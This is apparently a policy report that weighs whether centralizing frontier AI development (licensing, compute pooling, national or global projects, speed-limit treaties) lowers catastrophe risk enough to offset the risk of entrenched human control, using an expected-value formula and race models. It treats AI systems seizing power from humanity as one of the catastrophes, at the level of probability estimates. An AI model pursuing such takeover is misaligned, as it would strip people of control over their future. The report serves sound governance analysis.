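# How to count the costs of safety interventions that centralize AI development

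## Which safety proposals would centralize AI development

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of them want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. Many of the people closest to this work think it could end in catastrophe. In May 2023, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Bengio recounts in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly disagreed.

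Some AI safety proposals would centralize development, meaning that fewer independent actors could develop frontier AI or decide how its development proceeds. A government might require licences, merge the computing power of several companies, or allow only one laboratory to develop frontier AI. Supporters expect that having fewer rivals would reduce race dynamics, the pressure on developers to cut safety work in order to be first. Opponents worry that the remaining actors would have enormous power and few competitors, and might stay in that position.

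### Three things that can concentrate

"AI is becoming concentrated" can mean at least three things. Development concentrates when few organizations can train the best models. Supply concentrates when few companies run the models and sell access to them. Control over use concentrates when few people decide what the models do. Each can change without the others. One laboratory could train every frontier model and still let hundreds of cloud companies run them, or a few companies could supply everybody while their customers adapt the models and use them however they like.

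The AI industry in 2026 is centralized in some respects but not others. A few firms do the development, and supply is probably consolidating too, because serving advanced models takes vast data centres. Control over use looks far more dispersed, since many users and businesses choose the tasks. AI can therefore be correctly described as highly centralized or highly decentralized, depending on which of these is meant.

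The distinction also matters for the risk that AI systems will act as one and seize power. That fear assumes that control over all of them ends up in one place, which seems less likely while millions of people steer the systems towards different ends, even if three companies trained them all. But copies of one model share its flaws, so if its training went wrong, a variety of users may not help much.

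### From licences to a global monopoly

The proposals below run from the one that leaves the most independent developers to the one that leaves a single developer.

Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a frontier model. Firms that cannot meet the standard, or cannot afford to prove that they do, stay out. Licensing aims to prevent careless releases, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or that its makers cannot control. Senator Adam Schiff introduced a current example, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model and independent verification organizations do the checking. Because the bill restricts release,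 it first affects supply. It would reduce the number of developers only if the cost of approval drove some of them away, which opponents of licensing have warned about since 2023.

Compute pooling, in which a government puts the computing power of several firms or states under joint control, would centralize development further. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, so firms that gave up their chips could no longer train one alone, and the pool's joint managers would decide who could compete. Pooling is meant for a race so close that nobody dares to slow down. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a version of pooling in one of its two endings. The US president uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry, to move most of the trailing American companies' computing power to the leading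 one, which then uses its larger lead over China to do safety work. *AI 2027* presents this as something that might happen and does not recommend it.

A single project is one organization with a legal or practical monopoly on frontier AI development in a country, an alliance or the world. It is meant to prevent theft of the models, racing among domestic firms, and a hostile state developing advanced AI first. In a national project, the executive branch and a small group with security clearances make the decisions, while domestic competitors, foreign governments and most of the public have no say. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and largely welcomed such a project in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project.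 The commission mainly wanted to beat China, so it is debatable whether its recommendation counts as a safety proposal.

Several allied states could also run the project together. The member governments would make decisions under voting rules that vary by plan, and other states would have no part in it. The usual version excludes China. An alliance is meant to address the further danger of one country dominating the rest, which a national project makes worse. In March 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought modelled such a project on the satellite consortium Intelsat. Bengio had earlier argued for a looser multilateral network of laboratories that would research safe and defensive AI. Such a network would preserve several research groups and need not be a single project.

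The most centralizing proposal is a single global laboratory with a ban on all others. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in October 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Its member states would govern it together, and a worldwide moratorium would shut out every company and national programme. The aim is to end the race by removing all competitors.

Ranking the same proposals by how few people make the decisions would give a different order. A national project leaves room for developers in other countries but can put one president in charge of the most powerful technology in the country. MAGIC leaves a single developer, overseen by many governments. Which is more dangerous depends on whether one worries more about having few laboratories or having few people who can block their decisions.

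### Limits that leave many developers in place

A safety agreement can leave multiple developers in place. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Every developer would keep its staff and chips and face the same cap. Even a low cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A treaty on research transparency, under which developers open their work to one another or to inspectors, would do even less to reduce the number of developers. It might add competitors, since developers who were behind would learn from the leaders.

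Enforcing the cap, however, gives somebody the power to inspect data centres, rule on violations and decide when the cap can rise. Finke recommends a fixed period of restriction, with a new organization founded at the start to set the conditions for development afterwards. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice, roughly the fastest that a frontier data centre has been built so far, so that signatories could react if an outsider began to catch up. His treaty relies mostly on states' concern for their reputations to secure compliance. He also mentions a stronger design from other researchers, in which signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. This spreads the power to halt development across several governments, though that power is still very large.

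Such authority could also continue after it is no longer needed. Finke found that none of the earlier arms-control and environmental agreements he examined, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. He expects companies to work hard to technically satisfy any condition for relaxing the cap, and notes that other actors might spend money to keep the restrictions after safe development had become possible.

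The same thing can happen inside one country. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The number of developers would stay the same, but one department would have this power over all of them.

### Where policy stood in late 2026

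Any estimate of these proposals' costs needs a baseline of what would happen without them, including the centralization that would occur anyway. Much of that centralization was already under way by the end of 2026.

Few firms lead AI development. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out in late November to press AI companies about the risks, his office named the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's.

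The US government has not nationalized any of these firms, but it has moved closer to them. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system whose coverage outsiders cannot check. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier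 AI models* (2026) also reports a White House official's statement that the government does not approve private releases. Both accounts could be true if the administration exerts control through requests that companies find hard to refuse.

The administration publicly favors cooperation. On September 29 the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the industry accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

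Congress has passed none of the licensing bills. A Senate draft in September combined a power to block unsafe models with a clause overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Three newer bills drop the idea of overriding stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

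- MONITOR requires approval before release.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre require companies to observe limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

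SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published its outline on November 19, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January, which makes some law more likely, though Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

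Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to notify the European Commission, but they do not need a license to train models. In China, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator since 2023 before offering many generative AI services to the public. China's leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, remain separate companies, and neither China nor the EU has announced plans to combine AI development into a single project.

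A joint project between the United States and China looks unlikely. At the start of October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), although the two governments had just agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The newest proposals would set shared limits without restricting the number of developers. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The same statement credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, so OpenAI is not asking for a monopoly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI has not specified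 where the first limit should sit, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those gaps matter here because the centralization would come from a checker with real powers.

Anthropic's chief executive made a related case that day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

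Britain wants governments to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public confidence that AI does good. None of them calls for a joint laboratory or for fewer developers. Britain will seek this agreement before it legislates at home, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

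### Nationalization by small steps

Some AI governance researchers expect what they call soft nationalization in the United States, in which the government gains control of private laboratories one policy at a time. They think it is wrong to picture a Manhattan Project, with the state taking over laboratories all at once, as people tend to do when they talk about a national project.

They first argue that a takeover would be difficult. The nuclear programme of the 1940s had no large private industry to absorb, whereas frontier AI has drawn more than $1 trillion in private funding, and some of the laboratories are part of companies such as Google, whose other businesses depend on them. Seizing them would provoke a long legal fight, wipe out shareholders' money and end the competition that many American policymakers credit for the country's lead. The government can also get most of what it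 wants by less drastic means. It can post resident inspectors, as it does at nuclear plants, require approval for large training runs, or decide who the customers are. In an emergency it can take seats on boards or choose executives, as it did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. On this view full ownership is a last resort, and it becomes hard to tell whether the government is regulating the industry or running it.

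Events in 2026 fit the prediction fairly well. Previews before release, government influence over who gets access, and bills that would put evaluators inside companies are all the kind of steps it expected, and there has been no takeover. However, a few months of policy under one administration is weak evidence for a long-run trend, and a severe incident or a sudden Chinese lead could still cause an abrupt takeover.

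If control does arrive piecemeal, it will change how much a licensing law centralizes AI development. The MONITOR Act is a big step towards centralization compared with the nearly unregulated industry of 2023, but a smaller one compared with an unpublished framework that companies already feel bound to follow. Hashim and colleagues say that it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The Act might even disperse some authority if it moved decisions from private conversations with the White House to a regulator with written rules that courts and Congress can examine.

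## How to set up the comparison

A policy that moves AI development into fewer hands might make catastrophe less likely and permanent rule by a small group more likely. Weighing one against the other takes a common scale. A simple one gives a catastrophe the value 0 and gives the value 1 to a good future in which many people and groups have influence. The expected value of a policy is then:

V = (1 − c) × [(1 − q)(1 − l) + q × d]

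- c is the catastrophe probability, the chance that AI systems take power from humanity, or that AI-enabled misuse or war destroys most of the future's value.
- q is the entrenchment probability, the chance of entrenched control if humanity avoids catastrophe. Entrenched control means lasting rule by a very small group of people whom others can no longer remove.
- d is the value of the future under entrenched control. A dictatorship half as good as the plural future would have a d of 0.5, and one worse than extinction would have a negative d.
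- l is the pluralism loss, the share of a free future's value that disappears because fewer actors, ideas and ways of life had influence.

The factor 1 − c is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the square bracket is the average value of the futures that avoid it. Nobody has entrenched control in a share 1 − q of these futures, which are each worth 1 − l. A small group rules in the rest, which are each worth d.

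The entrenchment probability, q, covers only futures without a catastrophe, because no human clique is in charge if AI systems have taken power. If the probability of catastrophe, c, is 50% and q is 23%, the overall chance of entrenched control is 11.5%. Entering 11.5% as q would understate the risk by half. A policy that cuts c from 50% to 40% without changing q raises the overall chance from 11.5% to 13.8%. That rise shouldn't count against the policy, because it happens only because more futures avoid catastrophe.

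The formula is a simplification made for this report. It treats extinction, AI takeover and a ruinous war as equally bad, and it leaves out losses from delay. It closely resembles the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future if we do. Forethought sets the value 1 much higher, at about the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance of survival above 80% and the value of the future given survival below 10% on that scale. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, raising the value of surviving futures to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. Changing what counts as 1 multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it can't change which policy scores highest.

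### A worked example

Suppose q is 23% without the policy and 35% with it, d is 0.2, and l is zero. The 23% comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), by the pseudonymous author nonplus. The other figures are illustrative.

The bracket is 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.2 = 0.816 without the policy and 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72 with it. Because the policy makes surviving futures less valuable on average, it must raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by a factor of 0.816 / 0.72, or 1.133, to break even.

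If c starts at 50%, the policy must cut it by 6.7 percentage points, raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to 56.7%. If c starts at 20%, the policy must cut it by 10.7 points, which is more than half the risk. If c starts below about 11.8%, even eliminating the risk of catastrophe would not make the policy worthwhile, because the policy lowers the value of surviving futures (the bracket) by 11.8% and would rescue a smaller share of futures than that.

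If the policy also reduces pluralism, with l = 0.05, the bracket under the policy drops to 0.6875 and the break-even factor rises to 1.187.

| Starting c | Cut needed if l = 0 | Cut needed if l = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.7 points | 3.7 points |
| 50% | 6.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 20% | 10.7 points | 15 points |
| 10% | No cut is enough | No cut is enough |

A 5% loss of pluralism raises the minimum cut needed for the policy to be worthwhile by about two fifths, to just under 16%. The increase is this large because the loss applies to every future in which nobody seizes control, and those are still the majority.

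People who think catastrophe is unlikely should demand more of a centralizing policy than people who expect catastrophe, because they see less risk to remove and more good futures to damage. The required cut also depends heavily on d. With c at 50% and l back at zero, it is 9.2 points if entrenched control is as bad as catastrophe (d = 0) and only 1.3 points if it is nearly as good as freedom (d = 0.8). Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about the policy because they have different views of what a small ruling group would do.

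Nobody knows c or q to within a few points, so the arithmetic is mainly useful for finding out which number a disagreement depends on.

### Real projects and real markets

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz complained that much writing on public policy compared an ideal with an existing, imperfect arrangement, when the choice was between two imperfect arrangements. He called this the nirvana approach, in a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's chapter *The Nirvana Approach* (2023). One of the errors he thought it encouraged was "the people could be different fallacy".

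In arguments about AI, it is easy to compare an idealized version of one arrangement with a flawed version of the other, which settles the result before anyone estimates anything. A supporter of a single project may imagine it staffed by patient scientists under an honest president, and compare it with companies as they are now, racing and lobbying. An opponent may compare a project run by a would-be autocrat with well-regulated companies that compete to be the safest.

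Both options, a single project and several, cover a wide range. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) describes single projects from an unchecked monopoly, whose leaders are also influential in government, to an accountable body that lets many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. With several projects, regulation might reliably prevent dangerous outcomes, or it might waste safety staff's time and prevent nothing. Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions matters much more than the number of projects.

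The good versions of both options also tend to go together, since the same US government would either run the project or regulate the companies. A fair comparison therefore assumes the government is equally competent in both cases. If it is too incompetent to write decent rules for three companies, we shouldn't assume that it would manage a monopoly well. It might still be better at one job than the other, but that has to be argued for, for example by showing that it lacks the staff to supervise several firms but could secure a single site.

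### Concentration that would happen anyway

The policy in the worked example raises the probability of entrenchment by 12 points, from a baseline of 23% to 35%. Someone who attributed all 35 points to the policy would conclude that it must cut c by 19.4 points from a starting 50%, when the right answer is 6.7. If power is going to concentrate more than the example assumes, so that q would be 30% without the policy, the required cut falls to 2.8 points.

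The 23% is not quite a baseline either, because it is nonplus's forecast of what will happen, and some of the ways the outcome could occur presumably involve governments centralizing AI. The figure for a world in which they don't could be lower, which would make the policy look worse.

The same comparison applies to benefits. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but only the racing that regulation would not have ended counts as a benefit of the project. Forethought adds that competition sometimes improves safety, because developers scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. It also notes that teams inside a single project could still race one another.

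Some people extend the baseline argument by saying that if centralization will happen whatever anyone does, bringing it about early has no downside, and it is better to start on a good version now. Forethought accepts this reasoning but doubts that centralization is inevitable, and replies to three arguments for inevitability.

One argument is that training runs will become so expensive that only one developer can afford them. Forethought answers that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second developer could enter, split the revenue and still make money. Rising costs would then reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. This calculation seems optimistic to me, since competition between two sellers usually lowers prices, which may leave less revenue to split. But antitrust law also pushes against a monopoly.

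Another argument is that the leading developer will use AI to speed up its own research until nobody can catch it. Forethought takes this danger seriously. To prevent it, Forethought suggests that governments could make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. People also argue that national security will force the government to take over. Forethought replies that governments already work closely with private firms through defence contracts and partnerships.

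These replies show that centralization is avoidable, which is enough to refute the claim that it is inevitable. But a baseline is a forecast of what governments will do. If nobody expects Congress to make the leading company sell its weights to competitors, the possibility of such a law shouldn't lower q much.

### Counting each harm once

Lists of pros and cons tend to mix outcomes with the steps that lead to them. An analyst might credit a single project with less racing, more time for safety research, and a lower risk of AI takeover, which counts one benefit three times. In the formula, that benefit belongs only in c. Better protection against theft can also be counted repeatedly, as security, as a longer lead over China, and as fewer dangerous models in criminal hands. The last two are separate effects, but security is valuable only because it leads to effects like these.

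Regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, has no symbol of its own, for the same reason. A captured regulator might approve unsafe models, which raises c. It might keep out newcomers, which raises l, or help a few incumbents make their position permanent, which raises q. An analyst who has included those effects and then subtracts more for capture counts them twice.

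An estimate of c borrowed from another writer may overlap with q. Many writers count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so their probability of catastrophe already includes some entrenched control. MacAskill, for example, lists "permanent disempowerment" beside extinction, which could cover rule by a human dictator as well as a takeover by AI. Anyone who uses such a figure for c should first check what it includes. d and l don't overlap, because l applies only to futures without entrenched control, and any loss of pluralism under a dictatorship is part of d.

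### Risks with a common cause

Taking c from one source and q from another and multiplying them can mislead, because some of the same factors affect both. According to Forethought, racing leaves developers less time and money for preventing both an AI takeover and a coup by people who control the AI. A single project that actually ended a race would therefore lower q in this way while raising it in others. The 12-point rise in the worked example has to be the net of these effects.

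A policy that prevents catastrophes makes a difference only in worlds that were heading for one, and those worlds may be badly run in other ways, so the futures it saves may be worth less than average. Forethought gives the example of a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, it has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one. If it is badly run, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. The average value across the two cases is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% figure.

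The same thing can happen with centralization. Suppose 50 of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe, and a policy rescues 10 of them. With the figures from the worked example, the 50 futures that survive without the policy are worth 50 × 0.816 = 40.8. With the policy, 60 futures survive, and if each is worth 0.72, the total is 43.2, a gain of 2.4. But if the 10 rescued futures have worse governments than the others, and their entrenchment probability is 60%, they are worth only 0.52 each. The total then falls to 41.2, and the gain shrinks to 0.4.

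The correlation could run the other way, so that the worlds in most need of rescue are the most valuable. Forethought gives the example of worlds where AI algorithms can become far more efficient than today's. The transition to powerful AI would be faster and more dangerous in those worlds, but a surviving civilization could do more with its computers. Forethought finds this argument less convincing than the one about badly run worlds and calls the matter debatable.

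### Choices that cannot be undone

So far the policy has been a single choice between centralizing and not centralizing, but a government can also wait. Waiting has value if the government will know more later and can't reverse its decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this argument about developments that permanently destroy a natural area. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Clearing the forest now rules out preserving it later, but an owner who waits can still do either and may learn in the meantime how valuable the forest is. Comparing only "clear now" with "preserve forever" leaves out what may be the best plan, which is to preserve the forest for now and decide later.

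Here is a version for AI, with invented values of V. A race between developers is equally likely to be dangerous or manageable, and the government will find out which in the next period. The government can't break up a single project once it has created one.

| Choice | If the race is dangerous | If the race is manageable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralize now | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| Never centralize | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
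| Wait, then choose | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A comparison of only the first two rows favours centralizing now. Waiting is better than either immediate commitment, because the government then centralizes only if the race turns out to be dangerous. The option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two commitments, here 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075.

This gain depends on learning something that could change the decision. If the evidence next period points the right way only three times in four, the option value falls to about 0.03, and if there is no new evidence it is zero. The gain also depends on the single project being permanent. If the government could dissolve the project as easily as create it, it could centralize now, split the project up in the manageable case, and get the same 0.60. How much extra caution centralization deserves therefore depends largely on whether anyone could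 still break up a project that held the best AI systems.

Option value is also easy to count twice. The OECD stresses that it is the improvement from making the decision in a better way, not a separate benefit to add to the list, so an analyst who has included the choice to wait has already counted it. It also may not be large. A study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, summarized by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. If the same holds for AI, it would make sense to work on c, q and d first, although forest conservation is a distant comparison.

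Waiting also carries two risks that the table leaves out. If there is more than a 12.5% chance of catastrophe during the wait, centralizing now becomes the better choice. The same is true if, in the dangerous case, there is more than a 75% chance that the government will have lost the ability to centralize by the end of the wait. The OECD describes a similar tension in climate policy, where both spending on emissions cuts and damage to the climate are hard to reverse.

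Failing to centralize can be irreversible too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could make governments lose their ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse and another six as difficult to reverse. The paper covers restrictions on training in general, but enforcing a ban on rivals to a single project would require much the same ability to find and stop other developers. One of the five is progress in algorithms, which reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of the reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year, and at some point small groups of unmonitored chips would be enough to reach that level. Another is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model, since no government could currently prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

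Barnett thinks nobody can tell in advance where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. But nobody knows how powerful a single project could become before it was too late to dissolve it, either, so the argument for acting early supports measures that keep both choices open better than it supports an immediate monopoly. Most of Barnett's proposals are measures of this kind. Governments would track AI chips, develop ways to monitor their use, and require companies to report what their models can do. Even these proposals would centralize AI development a little, because Barnett would keep chip manufacturing concentrated and limit direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead.

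## How far centralization would lower the risk of catastrophe

The benefit of a centralizing policy depends first on c, the probability of catastrophe without it, because the policy can't remove more risk than exists. Published estimates of c range from about 3% to about 75%.

The low figure comes from a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

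Prominent people in the field often give higher estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20% from Yoshua Bengio (in 2023) and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists an estimate of about 50% for extinction from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. He also lists a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The 75% is an example figure in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything.

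Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Williams and the AI Futures Project assume little or no restraint, so their figures are too high for a baseline unless one expects no restraint. The surveyed researchers had to cover every future, including ones where progress stalls, and they answered before three years of very fast progress. A lot of real disagreement remains, and asking AI systems doesn't settle it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question. Their median was 10%, with a much narrower spread than among people, but the models learned from much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence.

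In the earlier worked example, if the risk of catastrophe (c) is below 11.8%, even removing all of it would not justify the policy. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk below that threshold. At Bengio's estimate of 20%, the policy would have to remove about half the risk to be justified, but at 75%, a cut of 3.3 percentage points would be enough.

### Why rivals skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal argument for having fewer developers. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Everyone faces this risk, and the losers'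 precautions don't reduce it.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

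s = μ / (e × n)

with s capped at 1. More teams or more enmity mean fewer precautions. A larger μ means more precautions, because differences in capability then decide the race and skimping gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
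|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk in every row, and so does halving the enmity. In the first row, the risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity, so a treaty that halved the enmity among four teams would lower the risk as much as merging them into two. The risk rises when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that knows a rival is close drops precautions to stay ahead.

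Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. This exception arises where the risk is already low, so it's a poor argument against merging laboratories in a dangerous race.

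A bigger weakness is that, in the model, a developer without rivals chooses total safety, because it has nobody to beat and can make its AI as safe as it likes. Real developers don't know how to make superintelligence safe, however slowly they work, and a monopoly could still hurry because of investors, an election or ambition. The model therefore measures only the risk that comes from racing.

### How many laboratories, or how fast they go

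Later models suggest that limiting speed could lower the risk more than a merger would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the months in which AI takes over AI research. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to accumulate, which lowers the danger at every later stage. But with three laboratories, each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and one that slows down may lose the market.

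These incentives make a racing laboratory very reluctant to wait. In Gan's example, it accepts another month of delay only if that lowers cumulative hazard (roughly, the total risk over the period) by 8.3 percentage points. Three laboratories under a common rule would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5 points of the roughly 8-point difference.

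| Arrangement in Gan's example | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 53% |
| Three, each spending 25% of its computing power on safety | 54% |
| Three under a common speed rule | 6% |

Removing one of three laboratories cuts the risk by 22 points, about as much as making all three devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%. The common rule cuts it by 69 points and leaves every laboratory in business. Setting the number of laboratories to one in Gan's formula produces the same pace as the rule, so in this model a monopoly lowers the risk no more than a well-enforced limit on three companies would.

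The size of these effects depends heavily on the inputs. Gan takes the 75% full-speed risk from the AI Futures Project and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to 40%. The model therefore assumes that extra time makes AI much safer. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead, the common rule would still lower it to about 4%.

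*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a smaller share to safety and a larger share to speed. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, since a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. In the paper's model, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when few firms are left, because they can invest in both safety and speed, but makes it more dangerous when there are many. Pooling chips in one company while several others keep racing may therefore reduce the risk by less than one would expect from the number of chips pooled.

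Two firms might even hold back without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety knowledge, which grows at a steady rate. The firms race if the danger is small, but if it is large enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Merging the firms would then do little to lower the risk. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, but teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other, which is a poor fit for a long race.

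People may not be so responsive to danger, though. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk. If executives behave the same way, the companies that are behind are the most worrying, and a merger would at least remove their reason to take unsafe risks. A laboratory game is weak evidence about the people who run trillion-dollar companies, but it is some reason not to rely on fear of disaster to slow them down.

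### One mistake is enough

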